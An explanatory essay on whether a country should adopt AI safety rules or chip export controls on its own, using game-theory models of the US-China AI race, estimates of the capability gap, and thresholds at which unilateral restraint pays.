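# Regulating AI or restricting chip exports alone when rivals respond

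## The decision and the responses that can change it

A unilateral measure is a rule or restriction that one jurisdiction adopts without requiring others to do the same. The two main kinds in AI policy are safety rules and export controls. A safety rule is a legal duty on AI developers meant to reduce harm, such as testing, audits, or limits on training or release. An export control is a legal limit on selling specified technology abroad, or on giving foreigners remote access to it. In AI, that technology is mainly advanced chips. The European Union and several American states have passed safety rules, and the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, all without making these measures conditional on a rival's agreement.

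Acting alone is quicker than negotiating, and sometimes it is the only option. But rivals, firms and allies then react, and their reactions can shrink the benefit, multiply it or turn it into a loss. A government has to decide whether the measure beats doing nothing once everyone has responded, so it must forecast those responses as well as assess the measure itself.

### Whom each instrument constrains

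A safety rule mainly constrains developers in the country that adopts it, though foreign firms that sell there may have to comply too. The rival state loses nothing, and it may gain because its developers face a slower competitor and because some of the dangers cross borders. If American testing stops a model that would have helped somebody build a pathogen, for example, people in China are safer too. China might respond to an American safety rule because it sees an opening or because it worries about the same dangers.

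An export control mainly constrains the rival. American chipmakers lose some sales, but the control is meant to leave Chinese developers with less compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems). This harms China from the first day, which gives it reasons to evade the control, make its own chips and punish the country responsible. Even an accurate forecast of how Beijing would respond to a testing law is therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to a chip ban.

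The usual objection to a safety rule concerns the lead, the gap in capability between the state ahead (the frontrunner) and the state behind (the laggard). In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the claim that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it rests on three premises: that a lead won through speed lasts, that rules slow developers appreciably, and that being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. He rejects all three. His list is useful even to someone who accepts them, because it identifies the quantities behind the claim. A rule's effect on the lead is roughly how much it slows developers, multiplied by how long the lost ground stays lost.

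### The vocabulary of strategic response

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A best response is the choice that serves a player best given what the other player does. A dominant strategy is a best response whatever the other player does, so a player who has one doesn't need to predict what the rival will do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing course alone, though both may be unhappy with the result.

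In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, the philosophers Babic and Wong (2026) illustrate the idea with the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards a cliff, and whoever swerves first loses, but if neither swerves, both die. An equilibrium is for one driver to swerve and the other to drive on. They contrast this with the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. That game has two equilibria, one in which everyone hunts the stag and one in which everyone hunts rabbits, and the first is better for all of them.

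Actions are strategic complements when more of an action by one player makes the other want to do more of it too, as with joining the hunt in a stag hunt. They are strategic substitutes when more by one makes the other want to do less, as with driving on in chicken. A country that restrains its AI development therefore leads its rival to show more restraint if restraint is a complement, and less if it is a substitute.

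Moving first means acting visibly, before the other player chooses, in a way that is hard to undo. This helps the first mover when the other player's best response is one the first mover wants. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins because the other driver's best response is to swerve. A country that binds its own developers gains no such advantage if its rival's best response is to speed up.

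Babic and Wong argue that AI competition is a stag hunt because one person's use of a model does not stop another person from using it. This is true of a model that anyone can download, but it less obviously applies to being first to reach a decisive military or economic capability. Whether AI competition is a stag hunt depends on the payoffs.

### Two invented examples

Suppose a country adopts a safety rule that shrinks its lead over a rival, a loss of 2 points in arbitrary units of national benefit. The rule also reduces a risk that both countries share, which is worth 1.5 points to the adopter. If the rival does nothing, the adopter is half a point worse off. If the rival adopts the same rule, both slow equally, so the adopter regains its lead and the reduction in risk doubles, for a net gain of 3 points.

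To see whether the rival would match, suppose its payoffs mirror the adopter's and any lead one country loses, the other gains. The home state's result comes first in each cell of the table.

| | Rival has no rule | Rival has the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Home state has no rule | 0, 0 | 3.5, −0.5 |
| Home state has the rule | −0.5, 3.5 | 3, 3 |

The game is now a prisoner's dilemma. Having no rule is a dominant strategy for both countries, since it gives a country 0 instead of −0.5 if the other has no rule, and 3.5 instead of 3 if the other has one. The only equilibrium is no rule in either country, although both would prefer the outcome where both have a rule and each gets 3.

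Small changes to the numbers produce a different game. Suppose a second rule cuts the risk by 2.5 rather than 1.5, because a disaster in either country harms both and protecting only one achieves little. Each country then gets 4 if both regulate, while a rival that stays out gets 3.5. Matching becomes the rival's best response, the game becomes Babic and Wong's stag hunt, and the home state can get the rival to match by regulating first. Even with the original payoffs, the home state can make matching the better choice by credibly threatening to repeal its rule unless the rival matches it. The rival then gets 3 for matching and 0 for staying out, instead of the 3.5 it would get for staying out without the threat.

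With the original numbers, adopting the rule alone is justified only if it raises the chance that the rival matches by more than about 14 percentage points. If the chance of matching is *p*, the expected result of adopting the rule is 3.5*p* − 0.5, which is positive once *p* passes one in seven, or about 14 percent. That calculation assumes the rival matches *because* the home state went first. If the rival was going to adopt the rule anyway, the home state would have gained 3.5 by doing nothing. Showing that the home state's rule would cause a large enough increase is much harder than showing that the rival has a 14 percent chance of adopting the rule.

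Suppose an export control would be worth 10 points to the home state if the rival did not respond. The rival's firms turn to domestic chips and more efficient methods, which removes 4 points of the benefit. Its government also retaliates, which does 7 points of harm to the home state. The control's net value is then 10 − 4 − 7 = −1.

The control would still be worth having if the rival responded only with substitution, which leaves a net gain of 6 points, or only with retaliation, which leaves 3. Together, the two responses make it a mistake. Two analysts who each studied one response could therefore both wrongly conclude that the control is worth having. Uncertainty about retaliation helps the case for the control somewhat. If substitution is certain, the expected gain stays positive until the chance of retaliation reaches six in seven. The control can also look better early on than it will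 later, because it denies the rival chips immediately, while new chip factories take years to build.

### The responses to estimate

Seven responses cover most of what a government needs to forecast.

| Response | What happens | Effect on the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | The rival adopts a similar rule | Restores the lost lead and deepens the cut in risk |
| Racing | The rival speeds up, to use an opening or out of alarm | Costs more lead and adds to the shared risk |
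| Relocation by firms | Developers move training, staff or launches to a laxer jurisdiction | Takes activity out of the rule's reach |
| Circumvention | The rival's firms obtain controlled chips, or their computing power, anyway | Shrinks what the control denies |
| Substitution | The rival turns to domestic chips or more efficient methods | Shrinks what the control denies, usually more each year |
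| Retaliation | The rival imposes costs in return, perhaps in another trade altogether | Adds a cost that may have nothing to do with AI |
| Hedging by allies | Friendly states buy elsewhere, or decline to copy the control | Opens gaps and weakens later measures |

Matching and relocation belong mostly to safety rules, and the last four mostly to export controls. Racing can follow either.

The seven responses also affect one another. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an article on the technology site Tom's Hardware, described several at once. Chinese companies had been renting capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia, which is circumvention, and the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such rentals. The Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) has reportedly delayed releases because it lacks advanced chips. Another,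 DeepSeek, is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which is substitution. Closing one route makes the others more attractive, so a forecast that estimates each response separately and adds them up will probably miss these interactions.

### Why chips can be controlled

Most technology spreads regardless of what governments do. A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Advanced chips are easier to restrict because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, followed by AMD and a few others, such as Google. One foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of them. Foundries need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them.

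A government with influence over these few companies has a say in almost every advanced AI chip. The United States has direct authority over the American designers. It has leverage over TSMC and ASML because both depend on American technology, and because Taiwan and the Netherlands are close partners. It can therefore set terms for chip exports as well as ban them. Babic and Wong recount that in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could export its H200 processors to China, with a 25 percent fee on all sales.

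Authority over a chip is strongest before it is sold. Afterwards the owner can resell it, smuggle it or rent out its computing power. Even so, China is short of compute. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the American advantage in compute at roughly sixteen to one, but also puts China's best models only about six and a half months behind.

### How far ahead the United States is

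The US lead over China matters because many in Washington treat it as a limit on how cautious the US can be. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, has argued that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

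The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, compares American and Chinese models. Using a method borrowed from school examinations, it gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. The lag is the time since American models first reached the best Chinese model's current ability. In May, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. The evaluation covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and it included tests that DeepSeek could not have seen. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish, the model appeared only two months behind. DeepSeek's own technical paper puts the gap at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the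 U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

By July the gap between Chinese and American models looked smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, matched an American model from December overall and one from February on hacking tasks, lags of about six and four months. This was a different model from a different company, so the change since May might not be a trend.

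Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which stay on their developers' servers. Between January and late May 2026, the best open models trailed by four months on average, or 8 points on Epoch's combined index of many benchmarks. The four-month figure uses a lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is *significantly* better. If the open model must score higher, the gap is six months. Epoch's figure is a rough proxy for the gap between China and the United States because the leading open models are mostly Chinese, but it was not designed to compare countries. If an American company released its best model openly, Epoch's gap would shrink without China getting any closer.

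Epoch also expects its figure to be an underestimate, because open models do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed developers sometimes hold back their best work. The essay *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability in its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The open-weight model GLM-5.2 equalled a closed model four months older on 70 short tasks, and one nearly seven months older on longer simulated attacks against whole networks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI is less confident in the network result because it tested fewer networks than tasks, and none of the networks had active defenders. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities,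 or about whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two American models made in April.

That last warning applies to every figure in months, because each measures how long ago American models were where Chinese models are today, not how long China will need to reach the present American level. After the April jumps, catching up could well take longer than those figures suggest. In the British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a newer Chinese model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A more recent entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October, puts the best open model six to seven months behind on hacking. The nine months that Tom's Hardware mentions is a projection based on chip shortages and tighter American defences against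 copying, not a measurement.

The gap looks very different when it is measured in percentages. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record, and Abiri's case that leads evaporate relies on a fall from nine percent to two. These figures depend heavily on which tests are included. In CAISI's May results, DeepSeek V4 and the best American model both scored 96 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, but on a private software test they scored 44 and 78 percent respectively. An average over tests on which both countries' models get nearly perfect scores will show a tiny gap even if the lag in months has hardly changed, so Abiri's first premise is stronger than his numbers make it look.

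None of these measurements shows what would happen to the gap if American developers slowed down. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if it could not follow American laboratories. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that Americans have already proved and buy the same specialised training data, so an American slowdown would leave them less to follow. The larger figure is a judgement about a situation nobody has observed, and Chinese laboratories with less to copy might do more research of their own. But if it is even half right, a month's delay in America shortens the lead by less than a month, and the 2-point penalty for the safety rule in the invented example is too large.

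## When restraint pays even if the rival races

In the first invented example, having no rule was a dominant strategy. Many people think the real competition between the United States and China has the same structure. On this view, America should race whatever China does, either to extend its lead if China holds back or to avoid losing if China races. A safety rule adopted alone would then benefit the rival. Whether they are right depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing, and on how much one country's caution reduces the risk. Most of the formal work concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly every economically relevant field, because both the prize and the danger are largest there.

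### Why close races are dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model in *Racing to the Precipice* that later authors have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster. The winner gets 1 if its AI works, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. When a rival's AI works, a losing team gets 1 minus its hostility towards that rival, so at a hostility of 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

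Suppose two teams with a hostility of 1 know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can overtake by dropping to just under 0.5. That gives the follower almost a 50 percent chance of success, whereas losing is worth nothing to it. The leader is secure only once it lowers its own safety to 0.3, because the follower would then have to abandon every precaution to catch up. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the hostility, up to a maximum of 1, so teams that are exactly level take no precautions. Halving the hostility in this example doubles the leader's safety to 0.6.

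Knowing about the rival's progress adds to the danger. If capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, two fully hostile teams have no chance of disaster under the formulas when neither knows even its own capability. The chance is 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when each knows both. A team that knows nothing prepares for an average race, while a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. By this logic, published estimates of how far China lags could be a hazard, especially when they show the gap closing. More competitors usually raise the risk too. With five teams that know nothing instead of two, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 60 percent.

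In this model, disaster is never worse than losing to a fully hostile rival. That limits what the model can show about restraint, since human extinction would presumably be worse than defeat for both sides.

### When catastrophe is worse than defeat

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that limit. Their paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and four quantities decide which is better:

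- The lead, Δ, combines advantages such as computing power and research progress. It is 0 when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and coming second to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*.
- The cost of catastrophe, *C*, uses the same scale, so a catastrophe gives each state −*C*.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how much the result depends on luck rather than on the lead. The authors describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it.

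A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Writing *s* for a state's own safety level and *r* for its rival's, the state's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty. A state that races while its rival pauses adds 0.15 to its lead. For example, when the states are level and uncertainty is 0.2, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 68 percent.

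A "pause" here is closer to developing slowly with every precaution than to stopping, because a state that pauses can still win. Much of what follows depends on this.

Each state has two thresholds. Above its cooperation threshold, it prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Above its unilateral threshold, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. Setting the payoffs from pausing and racing equal gives:

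Cooperation threshold = [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

Unilateral threshold = [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1

Here *s* is the safety level of a state that races, *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ, and *L* is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Applying the two formulas to the two states gives four thresholds. The frontrunner's thresholds are lower because it is less likely to lose.

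In this example, *W* = 1, which means coming second is worth nothing. The racing safety level is 0.85 and uncertainty is 0.2, so *B* is 0.75. The paper presents its results as graphs, so the figures below are calculated from its formulas.

| | Level, either state | Lead of 0.2, frontrunner | Lead of 0.2, laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing, *L* | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Cooperation threshold | 0.76 | −0.05 | 1.57 |
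| Unilateral threshold | 2.16 | 0.70 | 3.63 |

When *W* is 1, the unilateral threshold is the chance of a safe victory that a state gives up by pausing, divided by the chance of catastrophe that pausing removes. If the rival races, pausing lowers an evenly matched state's chance of winning safely from 42.5 to 32.1 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 10.2 percent. Giving up about 10 points of victory to remove about 5 points of catastrophe is worthwhile only if catastrophe is more than twice as bad as victory is good. Pausing is a much better trade for a frontrunner with a lead of 0.2, which gives up about 6 points of safe victory (62.1 to 56.2 percent) and removes more than 8 points of catastrophe (15 to 6.6 percent).

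Because its cooperation threshold is negative, the frontrunner would pause if its rival did, even if catastrophe were no worse than defeat. So with these numbers, racing is never a dominant strategy for the frontrunner. Racing is dominant for the laggard if *C* is below 1.57, and for both states if they are level and *C* is below 0.76.

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four situations. In harmony, the only equilibrium is for both states to pause, and in preemption it is for both to race. In trust, both outcomes are equilibria, as in the stag hunt. In subversion, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. With the numbers above, the cost of catastrophe decides which one applies:

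| | Level | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | *C* below 0.76 | *C* below 0.70 |
| Trust | 0.76 to 2.16 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Does not occur | 0.70 to 1.57 |
| Harmony | *C* above 2.16 | *C* above 1.57 |

At *C* = 1.8 and a lead of 0.2, the payoffs are as follows, with the frontrunner's first.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.44, 0.25 |
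| Frontrunner races | 0.49, −0.08 | 0.35, −0.04 |

The frontrunner does better by pausing whatever the laggard does. Its payoff is 0.73 instead of 0.49 if the laggard pauses, and 0.44 instead of 0.35 if the laggard races. The laggard would race against a racing frontrunner, but it does slightly better by pausing if the frontrunner pauses. The frontrunner's pause therefore leads the laggard to pause too, without a treaty or threat.

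At the same *C*, two level states are in the trust situation. A state whose rival pauses gets 0.50 for pausing and 0.39 for racing, but if the rival races it gets 0.137 for pausing and 0.155 for racing. Pausing is no longer dominant, though the loss from pausing alone is so small that a 14 percent chance of the rival pausing would justify it. (The match with the 14 percent in the earlier example is a coincidence.)

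Too large a lead can make the laggard unwilling to pause. At *C* = 1.8, mutual pausing is the only equilibrium for leads between about 0.05 and 0.27. Above that range, the laggard is so unlikely to win a careful race that it prefers to gamble on a hasty one. The frontrunner should still pause, but it can't expect the laggard to do the same.

No formula converts these leads into months, but a lead of 0.2 is a third larger than the 0.15 that racing gains. If racing instead of pausing gained about six months, a lead of 0.2 would correspond to about eight months. A longer slowdown would lose more ground, so the same eight months would correspond to a lead of less than 0.2.

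### Whether one country's caution makes anyone safer

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the think tank RAND, reach a much bleaker result about acting alone. They model a race between two countries to build AI that can substitute for people in most economic and military work. The first to build it gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the cautious one comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

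Against a cautious rival, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 1.6. When *c* is 1, the country does better by accelerating, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 3, it does better by staying cautious, and the game becomes a coordination game in which mutual caution is stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, also finds that adding dangers such as misuse and loss of control to a model can create conditions for cooperation.

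But if the rival is already accelerating, both countries suffer the catastrophe's harm, *c*, anyway. Caution then only makes a country more likely to come second, so accelerating is the best response however large *c* is.

The two models give different results for acting alone because they rest on different assumptions about where the danger comes from. Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's precautions matter, so in their model a careful frontrunner that still wins prevents a catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country's haste endangers everyone, whoever wins. They acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one and that this would change the game. If so, one country's caution would have some value even if its rival races.

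The case for acting alone also disappears if pausing means stopping completely. A state that stops can't win, so its racing rival certainly will, and the chance of catastrophe is still 15 percent, the same as if both had raced. A total halt to superintelligence research by one country against a determined rival therefore fails in both models.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, examines a halt of this kind. If both sides stop, nothing happens and each gets 0. Racing against a rival that has stopped pays only while the risk of catastrophe is below a crossover point. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 10 percent, and above that the game is a stag hunt. A 15 percent risk produces a stag hunt only if catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The other model's figure is much lower, at 0.76, because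 two "pausing" states in that model still get superintelligence safely, with an even chance of owning it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also see the race as a problem of trust, and they count great-power war and damage to liberal democracy among its dangers. Such arguments are good reasons to negotiate, but they don't justify restraint against a rival that will race anyway.

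Most actual safety rules require far less than a pause, so they are more likely to be worth adopting alone. The payoff function above also works for intermediate levels of safety. Suppose two states are level, the rival races, and the home state adopts a rule that cuts its own risk from 15 to 10 percent but puts it 0.05 behind. The rule is better than racing once *C* exceeds about 1.41, while a full pause is better only once *C* exceeds 2.16. At *C* = 1.8, then, only the moderate rule is worth adopting alone. Each additional precaution helps less than the one before because it makes the cautious state less likely to win, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk.

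### Whether level states should race less

Goldstein and Salib draw a seemingly opposite lesson about close races in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), published in Lawfare after DeepSeek released a model that rivalled recent American ones. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts 9.5 miles ahead should probably run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race, since each faces a high chance of death.

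Armstrong and his co-authors find that evenly matched competitors take the fewest precautions. That finding is about what rivals will do without an agreement, so it is compatible with the footrace argument, which is about what evenly matched rivals should agree to do. Goldstein and Salib accept that if the race can't be cancelled, both runners should run as fast as they can. Parity strengthens the case for a truce but doesn't help a country that slows down alone.

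They also discuss races with "momentum", in which every step ahead is worth more than the last. AI might work like this if better systems speed up the development of even better ones. The frontrunner then has the most to gain from racing harder, whereas in the model from Roussel and his co-authors it is best placed to pause. In that model, whoever finishes first gets the only prize, and a bigger margin of victory adds nothing to it. If the size of the margin matters, the frontrunner's unilateral threshold of 0.70 is too low.

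### How much the assumptions matter

The 15 percent risk comes from surveys of researchers. In the largest, which covered more than 2,700 people, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a one in ten chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, while median forecasts of extinction itself are often around 5 percent. These are opinions about advanced AI in general, but the model's risk figure should be the *extra* danger from racing instead of being careful, which nobody has measured. If racing added only 5 percent but gained as much ground, the thresholds for level states would rise from 0.76 and 2.16 to 4.28 and 9.61.

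Uncertainty matters nearly as much. If σ is 0.1 instead of 0.2, a small speed advantage is more decisive, and the thresholds for level states become 1.59 and 8.86. At *C* = 1.8, a frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 should still pause, but the laggard now races.

Lowering the winner's advantage makes pausing more attractive. With *W* = 0.7, the thresholds for level states fall to 0.23 and 1.22, so at *C* = 1.8 pausing becomes dominant even without a lead. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives reasons to doubt that the winner would take everything. America failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far more powerful than its opponents, and its advantage over China is much smaller. He adds that an AI could be able to wreck civilisation without being a reliable tool for dominating other countries. That would mean a low *W* and a high *C*, the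 combination most favourable to restraint.

The two states needn't agree about *C*. Each compares its own estimate with its own thresholds, so a frontrunner whose estimate is above its unilateral threshold can pause without knowing what Beijing believes. Whether Beijing follows depends on Beijing's estimate. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of the cost are rising, and point to open letters, American opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks and the new government safety institutes. This is good evidence that more people are paying attention, but we can infer little from it about how Chinese leaders would weigh a catastrophe against defeat.

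In the model, both states also choose only once, at the same time. If one state can pause first, two evenly matched states at *C* = 1.8 no longer have a trust problem, because the second does better by pausing too. Each must be able to verify that the other has paused. States can also change course during the race, so the timing of a pause matters as well as the decision to pause.

Neither country is a single player, because several developers compete within each. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government also has to win elections every four years, so it may value a quick success over a safer one that its successor would enjoy.

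Finally, the race in the model ends when somebody wins, but a losing state might carry on and build a dangerous system of its own. That possibility can strengthen the case for restraint. Suppose both states always finish, and each hurried system has an independent 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then about 28 percent if both states race and 15 percent if only one does. By pausing, a state removes its own contribution whether or not it wins, and the unilateral threshold for level states falls from 2.16 to about 0.69. A winner powerful enough to stop the loser would prevent this second danger, and people who think winning is decisive usually expect the winner to have that much power.

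### The case for racing

The former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a better argument for racing than the bare claim that it is the dominant strategy. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, he compares the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons, and warns that an authoritarian state could use it for conquest and for total control at home. He also takes the danger of accidents seriously, but thinks it is greatest in a tight race, which leaves no time for caution, and that a healthy lead would give democracies room for error. He thinks a treaty wouldn't provide that room because either side could break out of it and win.

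Much of this fits the models. In the one from Armstrong and his co-authors, the leader's safety comes directly out of its lead. In the threshold table, a lead of 0.2 cuts the cost of catastrophe at which pausing alone makes sense from 2.16 to 0.70. A country that slows down too early may therefore use up the lead that would have let it be careful later, when its systems are more dangerous. (The same reasoning can support chip controls that widen the lead.)

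The models may also understate how bad losing would be. *W* can't exceed 1 in them, so defeat is never worse than 0. If living permanently under a hostile power is as bad as winning is good, *W* should be 2. The frontrunner's unilateral threshold then rises from 0.70 to 2.40 and the laggard's cooperation threshold from 1.57 to 4.14, so both states race at *C* = 1.8.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute emphasises that China won't wait. After the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, he pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing it. Roussel and colleagues quote him as saying that an American moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (2026), he asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company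 had unveiled the first powerful language model in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind.

A pause would also delay the benefits of AI, which the models mostly leave out. In the model with the four thresholds, superintelligence still arrives when both states pause, and the model counts no loss from the delay. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, opposed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, partly because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Delaying those benefits would be a loss even if China stopped too, and leaving that loss out makes every threshold in the table too low.

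Still, this case supports building a lead more clearly than it supports never slowing down. If a lead is valuable because it lets a country be cautious, the country has to slow down at some point to benefit from it. Aschenbrenner's worry about treaties is also partly about trust. In a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, he mentions both the incentive to race and the fear that others will act on it. If racing were the dominant strategy, that fear would be irrelevant, since each side would race even if it were certain that the other had stopped.

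The 2022 scenario is less persuasive, because being a year or two late with chatbots would have been a commercial setback. Beall (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that America is in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and another towards superintelligence. A large *C* applies to the second race. In the commercial race, a country that slows its companies avoids much less danger in exchange for the lost sales, so racing may well be the dominant strategy.

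For superintelligence, the disagreement depends largely on how much ground the frontrunner loses by being cautious. Suppose an American slowdown also slows China by leaving it less to copy, as ChinaTalk's estimate implies, and the frontrunner loses only half as much ground as in the worked example. With *W* back at 1 and a lead of 0.2, its unilateral threshold falls from 0.70 to below zero, and it should pause whatever China does. If AI instead speeds up its own development, so that the frontrunner loses twice as much ground by being cautious, the threshold rises to 4.31.

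## How rivals adjust over time

The models in the previous section mostly give each state a single choice. In practice, a government can slow its developers for a few months, see what the rival does and then speed up again. Being able to reverse course makes restraint less risky to try. Each side can also respond when the other speeds up, but only if it notices in time.

### Two firms that can change speed

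In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so it never falls. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

Disaster can strike at any time while the more capable firm is above the threshold, but not otherwise. The hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes if it hasn't already, either stays constant or grows with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. If a firm pauses above the threshold, the danger remains until safety catches up, because the risky system still exists.

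A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed forever. In the pacing profile, when the firms are level with each other and at the threshold, they advance with it at speed *g*. If they are level but slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it races, while the leader decides when to stop and wait.

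### When restraint pays and when it lasts

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, and the firms start level on the threshold. Their expected profits, as a multiple of current profits, are:

Pacing together = 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)]

Racing together = 1/[*r* − (α − β) + λ]

Pacing together is at least as good as racing when λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β), meaning that the risk of losing everything is at least as large as the extra profit growth from racing. If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, profits grow by 4 percent per period under racing and 2 percent under pacing, so pacing is at least as good once λ reaches 0.02. With a discount rate of 0.10 and λ at 0.03, pacing is worth 12.5 times current profits and racing 11.1 times.

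The 0.02 cutoff comes from comparing payoffs, and passing it doesn't mean that racing stops. Below 0.02, permanent pacing can't be an equilibrium, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by racing. Above 0.02, pacing becomes possible, but racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α. This second cutoff depends on α but not β because, when the rival will race regardless, a leader that slows gives up its own growth and is hurt just as much by the rival's growth. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, the second cutoff is 0.05.

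| Hazard per period | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Equilibrium | Permanent pacing fails |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 0.05 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

Between the cutoffs, the firms face the same trust problem as the hunters in the stag hunt. If they are level, one firm can't make the world safer by slowing down, because its rival takes the lead and the danger continues.

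Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a firm with a small lead testing its rival. The leader is exactly on the safety threshold and slows to the threshold's pace, while the rival races until it catches up. If the rival then keeps racing and the former leader joins it, the former leader's payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. By the paper's formulas, its payoff is about 0.370 if the rival instead slows to the threshold's pace after catching up, so the test is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance of that. The numbers are only illustrative, but as in the earlier examples, the leader needn't be confident that its rival will follow.

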